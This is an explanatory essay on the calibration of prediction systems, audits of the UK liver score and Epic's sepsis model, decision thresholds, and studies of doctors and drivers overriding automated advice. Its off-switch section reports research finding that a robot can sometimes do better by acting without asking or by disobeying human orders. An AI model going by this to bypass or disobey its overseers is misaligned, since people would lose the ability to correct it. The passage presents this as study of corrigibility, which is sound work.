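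Lehmann and colleagues also tested *abstention*, in which a system passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. They removed the 10% of cases in which each model was least confident and measured its accuracy on the rest. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the images became more corrupted, and for a few models it became slightly negative.

Part of that decline would occur even if the models passed only errors to a human. If a model gets 84 of 100 images right, passing on ten errors raises its accuracy on the remaining 90 to 93%. If it gets only 15 right, passing on ten errors raises its accuracy to just 17% and leaves 75 errors that no human sees. But the models' selection of images was also poor. For about 10% of images across the corruptions, the corruption changed the model's internal representation more than usual and the model gave a wrong answer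 with over 90% confidence. A reviewer who receives only low-confidence cases would never see these. The corruptions were synthetic, so the results show how abstention can fail but not how often it fails with real clouds.

In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence in a safety predictor for a small physical car on an indoor track. The predictor uses one camera frame to estimate the probability that the car will still be near the centre of the track up to 50 frames later. They tested it in the dark, with blurred images, with disturbed steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays. Without correction, its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 22 points under blur to 37 in the dark.

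The predictor's confidence was almost useless for detecting disturbances. Given one disturbed frame and one normal frame, it identified the disturbed one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors of a second network, trained to compress and redraw ordinary frames from the track, identified it 83% of the time, because that network redrew unfamiliar frames badly. These errors also revealed many steering faults, because a car that steers badly soon reaches places from which the track looks unfamiliar. This warning may come early enough on a test track, but on a road the car could hit someone before its view looks unfamiliar.

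A language model can state its confidence in words, or a developer can read it from the probabilities the model calculates for each possible answer. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), by Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues, tested stated confidence. In one task, a version of Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. Newer models have since replaced that version, so its score is weak evidence about current systems, but the test shows that a model can badly misjudge its own performance even after finishing a task.

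Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, instead measured calculated probabilities, following image classifiers and a language model, Llama3-8B, through training. The expected calibration error (ECE) reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For one image classifier, the best-calibrated version came after 60 of 200 passes through the training data. A developer who releases the most accurate version may therefore gain a little accuracy but release a more overconfident model than an earlier version. Xie and colleagues propose saving the early version and penalising later ones if their probabilities move too far from its own.

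### Recalibration, guaranteed error rates and abstention

The simplest way to correct a model's stated confidence without changing the model is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number. The developer chooses that number using cases with known outcomes. If it is 2, a stated 98% becomes 87.5% and a stated 80% becomes 67%. The order of the cases stays the same, so temperature scaling can't correct a poor ranking.

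The number also depends on the conditions in which the developer collected the cases. When Lehmann and colleagues fitted it on clean images, the models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 40 points under the middle level of cloud. A more elaborate classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but raised it from about 4 points to 11 on clean images.

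Mao and colleagues instead made the correction larger for less familiar camera images. They also averaged the predictions for each frame and eight slightly altered copies of it. The table compares their method with temperature scaling and with density-aware calibration, an earlier method that also adjusts for unfamiliar images. The figures are ECE in percentage points, averaged over predictions from 5 to 50 frames ahead.

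| Correction | Darkness | Blur | Disturbed controls | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 22.1 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 30.5 | 16.6 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Density-aware calibration | 26.6 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 18.1 |
| Mao and colleagues | 16.5 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 12.7 |

The researchers had fitted their correction on other kinds of disturbance, so the improvement did not come from fitting it to the test conditions. A better-calibrated predictor may still be unable to tell safe moments from unsafe ones. When predicting 50 frames ahead in the dark, the original predictor did this only slightly better than guessing. The method corrects overconfidence mainly by moving estimates towards 50%, and a car with an estimated 50% chance of staying on course needs to slow down or stop.

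Conformal prediction, which can resize a predicted region to cover a chosen share of cases, can also guarantee an error rate for lists or alarms. A diagnostic program might list every condition it can't rule out, and its developer would make the lists just long enough to include the right condition in 90% of cases. The same method can set an alarm threshold. Suppose a robot has completed 99 tasks successfully, and its developer records the highest alarm score from each. She orders the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 90th. If the next successful task resembles the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. Ten of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

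This calculation is valid even for a useless alarm, which would have the promised rate of false alarms but miss most failures. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The guarantee no longer applies if the robot starts a kind of task it has never done.

Developers can use a similar method to decide when a system should abstain. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, let language models decline to answer science exam questions and allowed an error rate of up to 10% on those they answered. They used calibration questions to set a confidence threshold that should keep the error rate within that limit with 95% confidence.

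One model, Qwen3-4B, got 12.6% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a single threshold, it answered 85% and got 7% of those wrong on average. Even so, it exceeded the limit in 11% of 500 random splits of the data, more than twice the intended 5%. When the researchers changed the mix of easy and hard questions, a single threshold exceeded the limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials.

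Salem and colleagues then set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. Qwen3-4B stayed within the limit in all 500 trials but answered only 48% of the questions, and Gemma-3-4B answered 8%. A hospital using such a system would need enough staff to handle every question it refused. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate for a group of patients is at most 10%, a developer needs at least 29 answered cases from that group with no errors. If the developer divides the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion equally among five groups, each group needs 44. A group with fewer cases gets no guarantee of its own, however well the system works for its patients.

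*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when new cases do not resemble the calibration cases. The researchers built an alarm for robots that follow written instructions, such as putting the largest bowl in the left compartment of a drainer. A small network predicts failure from the robot's internal calculations, ideally before the robot drops the bowl in the wrong place. The researchers chose thresholds to limit false alarms and catch a minimum share of failures in time, with 90% confidence that both targets would hold.

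Tests of these guarantees used 14 simulated runs, each with some tasks held back. For false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, the method declined to certify any threshold in 4 to 7 of the runs, which at least warned the developer before the robot went into use. In the certified runs, both targets held on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%, depending on the limit. Some runs shared the same unfamiliar tasks, so the 14 runs included only ten different sets.

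An ordinary conformal threshold did worse, meeting the false-alarm limit in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks and in 57% to 71% on familiar ones. The familiar-task results are not a fair test of the method's guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate only on average over many calibration sets. A developer with only one set can get a rate above the limit even if the method has not failed.

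### The UK's liver score

Since 20 March 2018, the UK has used a national score to decide which patient gets the first offer of many donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as the patient's estimated five-year survival after receiving that liver, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Compatible patients receive offers in descending order of score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a doctor could not override the score and a patient could not appeal.

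The five-year limit (1,826 days) leaves out the decades that a younger patient may gain. Younger patients also tend to survive longer on the waiting list than older patients with equally severe disease, which reduces their calculated benefit. A patient group objected to the limit in 2015, before the scheme began. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that.

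*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), by Anthony Attia and colleagues, calculated scores for 1,808 patients assessed by the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Younger and older patients had very different median scores, even though standard measures of disease severity were about the same in both groups.

| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
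|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is close to the five-year maximum for both groups, so almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die on the waiting list, although its developers had justified it as also predicting survival after a transplant.

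In response to earlier criticism, the scheme's evaluators said that deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years. That is an important benefit, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the system it replaced. But the fall in deaths doesn't answer the objection about age, because a score that prioritizes the patients likely to die soonest should reduce deaths on the waiting list whether or not it increases the total years of life that transplants add. The scheme also replaced regional waiting lists with a national one in 2018, so comparing deaths before and after cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score.

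Adding cancer to a patient's details could also lower the patient's priority under the scheme, according to Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The software predicted that a patient would live longer without a transplant if he had cancer than if he did not, so a transplant appeared to benefit him less. For most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score.

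The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sets of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the contradiction appeared only when someone ran both on the same patient.

NHS Blood and Transplant's paper describes other weaknesses in the waiting-list estimates. The cancer model was based on only 660 registrations, and few patients were still waiting after two years, so there was little evidence for the last three years of a five-year estimate. The software also treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in the first year of the data, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The choice of year greatly changed the survival curve.

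Patients often left the waiting-list data because they received a transplant, usually when they were very ill. Treating them as ordinary censored records would have overestimated survival on the list, so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed.

The scheme's own monitoring showed the effect on cancer patients before the 2023 letter explained it. Its committee had raised concerns about how few offers these patients received, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group decided to set up a working unit to study new estimates. The unit ran 14 simulations using records up to 2016. It agreed to treat new patients like those from the latest years and to use survival curves that drew on other registries. The score was revised in 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients, but it kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting longer follow-up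 data or adjusting the score to produce an acceptable spread of ages among recipients, though someone would have to decide what spread is acceptable.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that calculates a sepsis score during a patient's stay. Because the model was proprietary, outsiders could study its performance only by comparing its scores with patients' records.

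In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the sepsis case 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

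At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms.

The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis prediction model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses one cause of error, the difference between a hospital's patients and those in Epic's original data. It also means that one hospital's audit may be of little use in judging how the model works at another.

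*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues, tested Epic's model on about 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 62% of the time when the test used scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It did about as well as guessing when the test used only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture. The model may therefore have learned partly from what doctors did once they were worried. A doctor who sees a high score after ordering a blood culture could take it as independent support for her suspicion, even though it partly reflects her own judgement.

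### Comparing a score with a doctor's judgement

Auditors can compare a score's estimates with outcomes to count its errors and find which groups they affect. To judge whether doctors should overrule the score, auditors also need to know what the doctors would have done without it. The Michigan audit provides partial evidence of this. Among the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 patients (7%) whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. In most of the other cases it flagged, doctors were already treating the patient.

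The alert may still be useful. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital system that used Epic's model. For some patients, the alert appeared in the record and also went to a pharmacist, while the others received standard care. Among 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist's involvement, but it measured how care changed when staff received the alert, which the Michigan audit could not do.

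A trial like this is much harder to run with livers, because a liver given to one patient is unavailable to another. Selective labels are also a problem, because nobody sees how long a recipient would have lived without the transplant. Even with a complete record of offers, an auditor would have to estimate whether the surgeon would have saved more years of life by choosing a different patient.

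## When an override should improve a decision

Whether to override a risk estimate depends on how likely the harm is and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory combines the two in the action threshold.

Let S be the cost of a needless stop, such as keeping a man in hospital who would have been fine at home. Let H be the cost of a missed harm, meaning the extra loss from going ahead when stopping would have prevented it. If the probability of harm is p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S, and going ahead has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping is better when

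p × H > (1 − p) × S

which rearranges to

p > S / (S + H)

If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Setting it requires only this ratio, so there is no need to put a price on a death, but someone still has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed harm.

The formula also gives the ratio implied by a threshold, so managers who set a threshold have chosen a ratio even if they never discussed one. The invented hospital's 5% threshold implies that a bad discharge is 19 times as serious as a needless stay, and lowering it to 3% would imply a ratio of about 32. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, while one who would wait until 20% treats it as four times as bad.

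Doctors can often find out more before choosing whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore uses two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests first between them. On the ward, testing might mean examining the patient again.

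### Updating the machine's estimate

Suppose a machine estimates the risk at 1%, and the operator notices a sign that is ten times as likely when danger is present as when it is absent. If that estimate is calibrated, about 100 of every 10,000 such cases are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. If the sign appears in half of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones, the operator will see it in 545 cases, 50 of them dangerous. The risk when she sees it is therefore 50/545, or about 9%.

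That is above the 4.8% threshold, so she should stop. Going ahead in all 545 cases would do as much harm as 1,000 needless stops (50 × 20), whereas stopping in all of them would result in 495 needless stops.

Odds give the same answer more quickly. A 1% risk is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 99. We can also use odds to work out how strong a sign must be to justify stopping. With a threshold of 5%, if the machine's estimate is 1%, the sign must be about five times as likely when danger is present as when it is absent. If the estimate is 0.1%, it must be about 50 times as likely. For the 79-year-old man, whose estimate is 3.4%, 1.5 times is enough. In the invented hospital records, 15 of the 21 low-risk patients who came to harm were confused, compared with 85 of the 679 who did not. Confusion was 5.7 times as common among those who came to harm, which raises the man's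 risk from 3.4% to about 17%.

The calculation is wrong if the machine's estimate already takes the sign into account. The 1% is then the risk for cases that have the sign, and an operator who multiplies it by ten counts the sign twice and will stop when she should go ahead. Of 100 such cases, one is dangerous, so the total loss is 99 if she stops in all of them and 20 if she goes ahead.

The overlap can also be partial. Hospital software may have no record of a patient's confusion but may have already taken into account the infection that caused it. The operator needs to know how much more common confusion is in dangerous cases than in other cases with the same risk score, and she can hardly judge this without knowing what information the software used.

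*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists and found that they wrongly treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both drew on the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight. In the paper's theoretical model, a person who only underweights the AI still benefits from seeing its prediction, but a person who ignores the overlap can make worse decisions with the prediction than without it.

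### Stopping and proceeding

If failing to prevent a harm is 20 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, overrides towards caution are justified when at least one in 21 is needed, while overrides towards risk are justified only when at least 20 in 21 turn out to be safe.

Suppose one patient coming to harm at home is as bad as 20 needless hospital stays. If a doctor keeps 100 patients in hospital against the software's advice, and only ten of them would have come to harm at home, she causes 90 needless stays but prevents harm equivalent to 200, a net gain of 110. If she instead discharges 100 patients whom the software would have kept in, and ten of them come to harm, she avoids 90 needless stays but allows harm equivalent to 200. That is a net loss of 110, even though she was right about 90 of the 100 patients.

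This is a good argument for giving operators more freedom to stop than to proceed. A hospital might let any doctor keep a patient in but require a second opinion before discharging someone the software rates as high-risk. The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator has a similar asymmetry, since surgeons can only adjust its risk estimate upward.

The argument assumes that stopping is fairly cheap and safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. If that crash would be as bad as the one the operator fears, the threshold rises with the chance of it:

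| Chance that stopping causes an equally bad crash | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |

If stopping carries a 10% chance of being hit from behind, an operator who puts the risk ahead at 9% should keep driving. When the chance of being hit from behind is 50%, she needs equal authority to stop and to proceed, and above 50% she needs freer authority to proceed. Often the best choice is a third option, such as slowing down and pulling onto the hard shoulder.

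A protective action can also fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the medical threshold to treatments that sometimes do not work. In the 20-to-1 example, if stopping prevents the harm only half the time and has the same downside when it fails, the threshold for stopping doubles to 9.5%.

Small harms can also add up. Keeping one extra patient in hospital overnight may only inconvenience that patient, but keeping fifty may leave someone in the emergency department without a bed. And some decisions have no cautious option. Withholding a liver from one patient means giving it to another, and a judge who detains a defendant to protect the public harms the defendant. Freer authority to stop therefore makes sense only where designers have identified a state that is safe for everyone affected.

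### Broken legs

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which overruling a formula is obviously right. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. Grove and Meehl explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that a formula may leave out such facts because each one is rare, even though together they may affect a sizable group of people.

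The danger is that experts find too many "broken-leg" cases, where an unusual fact seems to justify overriding the formula. An expert and a formula are equally accurate when they agree, so an expert who was usually right when they disagreed would be more accurate overall. Yet Grove's review of 136 studies found that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, about equal in 64 and less accurate in eight. In most of the studies, the experts had information that the formula lacked. Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong, and that experts remember the mistakes they corrected but forget the ones they introduced.

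Grove and Meehl acknowledge that in many disagreements with a formula, the expert has no special knowledge and has weighed the same facts less well or less consistently. Suppose a doctor and a formula disagree on 100 yes-or-no predictions. In 20 of these she knows a special fact and is right 16 times, while in the other 80 she is right only 28 times. She is right in 44 cases and the formula in 56, so the formula looks better. But if she overruled it only in the 20 special cases, together they would get 68 right. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this possibility. They recommended teaching experts to set a high threshold for overruling a formula.

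The cast is unusually strong evidence because anyone can verify it and everyone knows how it affects walking. To reduce Professor X's chance of going out from 84% to 1%, a cast would have to be about 520 times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out. Confusion is fairly easy to check but is much weaker evidence, since most confused patients in the invented records came to no harm. A parole board's impression that a prisoner has changed is both harder to verify and less clearly related to what he will do.

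Grove and Meehl's argument is about accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as being needlessly cautious, overrides towards caution can be wrong most of the time and still be worthwhile. Their warning about overrides therefore applies mainly to those towards less caution, where being right 60% or even 90% of the time is not enough.

### The off-switch game and obedience

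*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when a machine should let a human overrule it. In the model, a robot is considering an action but does not know how good or bad it would be for a human. The robot's only goal is to benefit her, and she knows what the action is worth to her. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch.

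Suppose the robot calculates a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −30. Acting immediately is worth 6 on average (9 − 3), and switching off is worth 0. If she always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 9, because she blocks the action whenever it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

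Waiting is worth less if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6, which is still better than acting. If she is wrong more than 25% of the time, the robot does better by acting without her. If the robot instead calculates a 99% chance that the action is good, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 3% of the time. An overconfident robot may therefore act without consulting a human who could have corrected it.

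The paper's own model of human error is more realistic than this fixed rate, because in it the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper also gives the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use to the human.

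The game covers a single decision. It also assumes that waiting does no harm, that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, and that they share a goal. But waiting can do serious harm in a moving car, and an insurer's software may have been designed to save the insurer money.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their example, an assistant program has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

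| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but cannot tell her which code it has, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. It should therefore sometimes act without asking her, even though she never makes a mistake with the information she has. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. A hospital that gives its doctors authority to override software should likewise show them the information the software has.

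In Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a human gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot has to infer from them what she values. The study proves that the best possible robot follows every order only if she never makes mistakes. Otherwise it does better on average by sometimes disobeying, and its long-run gain from disobeying is larger when she makes more mistakes.

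That result assumes the robot has a correct model of what the person giving orders might care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left some of those things out disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that obeyed every order. Hospital software with no field for a patient's confusion resembles the robot with missing features, because its model leaves out the doctor's reason for wanting to keep the man in.

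Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If too many are inexplicable, the model is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience for now. A hospital could similarly search its records for overrides that the software's inputs cannot explain.

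### What an operator needs

An override is most likely to help if the operator has relevant information that the software lacks. The operator's mistakes also need to differ from the software's. Suppose the software misses ten of every 100 dangerous cases and a doctor working alone would miss 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor will catch about eight of the software's ten misses. If her 20 misses include all ten of the software's, she will catch none, even though her accuracy is the same in both cases.

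A person overriding an automated system needs enough time to notice the danger, judge how much her information adds to the system's assessment, and act on it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in two seconds. Abstaining does not help if the car passes the decision to a human with only those two seconds left.

She also needs real authority, because pressure can shift her threshold. If managers criticise her for filling beds, she may start to treat a bad discharge as only four times as serious as a needless stay. Her threshold would then be 20%, and she would send home the confused man, whose risk is 17%. If she fears blame for any death, she may use a ratio of 100 to 1 and keep in almost everyone with a risk above 1%.

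### What the cost ratio leaves out

A patient who understands that he has a 17% risk can still refuse to stay in hospital. Doctors need his consent even when a calculation favours keeping him in. If he is confused, somebody first has to judge whether he can make that decision.

Some critics argue that statistical prediction deprives people of dignity by treating them as objects. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor who prescribes penicillin because studies show it works better does not have to be cold towards the patient. That answers a complaint about the doctor's manner, but a prisoner denied parole may want someone to listen to his reasons before deciding, even if the hearing would not make the prediction more accurate.

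The ratio also doesn't show who each error harms. In the hospital, the same man suffers whether the doctor keeps him in needlessly or sends him home too soon. But a judge who applied a threshold of 1/21 could detain 20 people who would not have offended to stop one person who would, and those 20 would gain nothing. If most of them came from one ethnic group or neighbourhood, the threshold could minimise total harm and still be unfair.

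Where one person bears both harms, as with a biopsy, that person has the best claim to set the ratio between them. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* combines the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease with the value the patient places on his current health. A car's passengers cannot reasonably set the ratio for the cyclists around it, and neither can a manufacturer that profits from a smooth ride, so a public body should set it. Leaving the choice to each operator is also unattractive, because two patients with the same risk and wishes could be treated differently depending on which doctor was on duty. Whoever sets the ratio should publish it, so people can challenge the threshold as well as the estimate.

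## Experiments on people who can overrule a machine

An operator improves decisions only if she rejects the machine's wrong advice more readily than its right advice. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the advice and counting *justified overrides* (rejections of wrong advice) separately from *unjustified overrides* (rejections of right advice).

### Doctors given right and wrong advice

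In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that seemed to come from an AI, although the researchers had written it. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. If the system had been about to give the doses automatically, the doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

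The first figure probably overstates how well doctors would catch subtler errors. The second is hard to interpret, because nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis. The doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely for the same patient, so some who stopped a safe recommendation may just have preferred another safe dose. In one of the two unsafe cases each doctor saw, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted the unsafe doses.

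In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors did not adopt the model's right answer in 36% of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and the model was right. They kept their own right answer in 65% of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

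Among those 48 cases, doctors kept their own right answer in 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one cited source supported the software's wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. This doesn't prove that the citations misled them, because the doctors rated the sources themselves, and a doctor already half persuaded by the software may have seen more support in them.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the harm from wrong advice more directly. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic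 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points.

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial compared scores, which don't show how often participants overrode the chatbot, rightly or wrongly.

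Other studies found both larger and smaller effects. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people reading X-rays became 13.4 points more accurate after correct feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students). In a crossover trial of lung pathology software, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 readings met the trial's definition of harm from adopting its errors.

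### Drivers who receive a suggestion

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 54 people in a driving simulator to accept or reject a car's suggestions about avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. The car first announced that it was right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time. People accepted its suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but their acceptance rate was always lower than the stated accuracy.

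Whether this was too little depends on how drivers value each outcome. In a separate survey, 315 people rated the outcomes from −10 to 10. Their average ratings for the collision task were:

| | Collision threatens | No collision threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver carries on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

If the car suggests carrying on and is right 90% of the time, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96, or about 2.1, and avoiding is worth about 0.8. At 60% accuracy the values are 0.1 and 2.4, so the driver should override the car. The two choices are worth the same at about 79% accuracy. If the car instead suggests avoiding, following it is better at any accuracy above 21%, because these drivers lose little by avoiding needlessly.

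At 90% and 99%, the average ratings favour following every suggestion in all three tasks. Many of the overrides at those levels were unjustified by those ratings, unless the drivers had noticed something on the road that the car had missed. The follow rate can't show how many were unjustified, because it combines responses to right and wrong suggestions.

Zhang and colleagues shortened the decision time in another experiment, with 54 people and a car whose suggestions were right 90% of the time. People with too little time tended to choose the safe option whatever the car suggested. With more than about 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best ones according to the ratings. They answered by pressing a key, so these times don't include the steering and braking a real driver would have to do.

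### Automation bias, undue distrust and the override rate

Automation bias can lead a doctor, for example, to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because the software did not flag it. *Undue distrust* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is right. Psychologists also call this algorithm aversion.

The same group of operators can show both. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, each to discharge a patient or keep them in hospital, and doctors follow or override the recommendations as shown in this invented table.

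| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 820 | 80 | 900 |
| Machine wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctors overrode 100 recommendations, as many as the software got wrong. But they followed 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and rejected 80 right ones, so 160 final decisions were wrong, compared with 100 if they had never intervened. A manager who saw only the 10% override rate might mistakenly think the doctors were catching the software's errors. On another ward with the same override rate, the doctors might reject 90 wrong recommendations and only 10 right ones, leaving 20 wrong decisions.

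The same problem appears in real data from a study by Chanda and colleagues. Doctors rejected the software's answer in 92 (42%) of the 219 cases where either the doctor or the software, but not both, was right at first. Of those overrides, 31 were justified and 61 were not.

Even the full table can't prove automation bias. A doctor who would have sent the patient home anyway appears in the same cell as one who changed her mind because of the software. To tell them apart, researchers need either each person's answer before seeing the advice or a comparison group that saw no advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice. That gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice.

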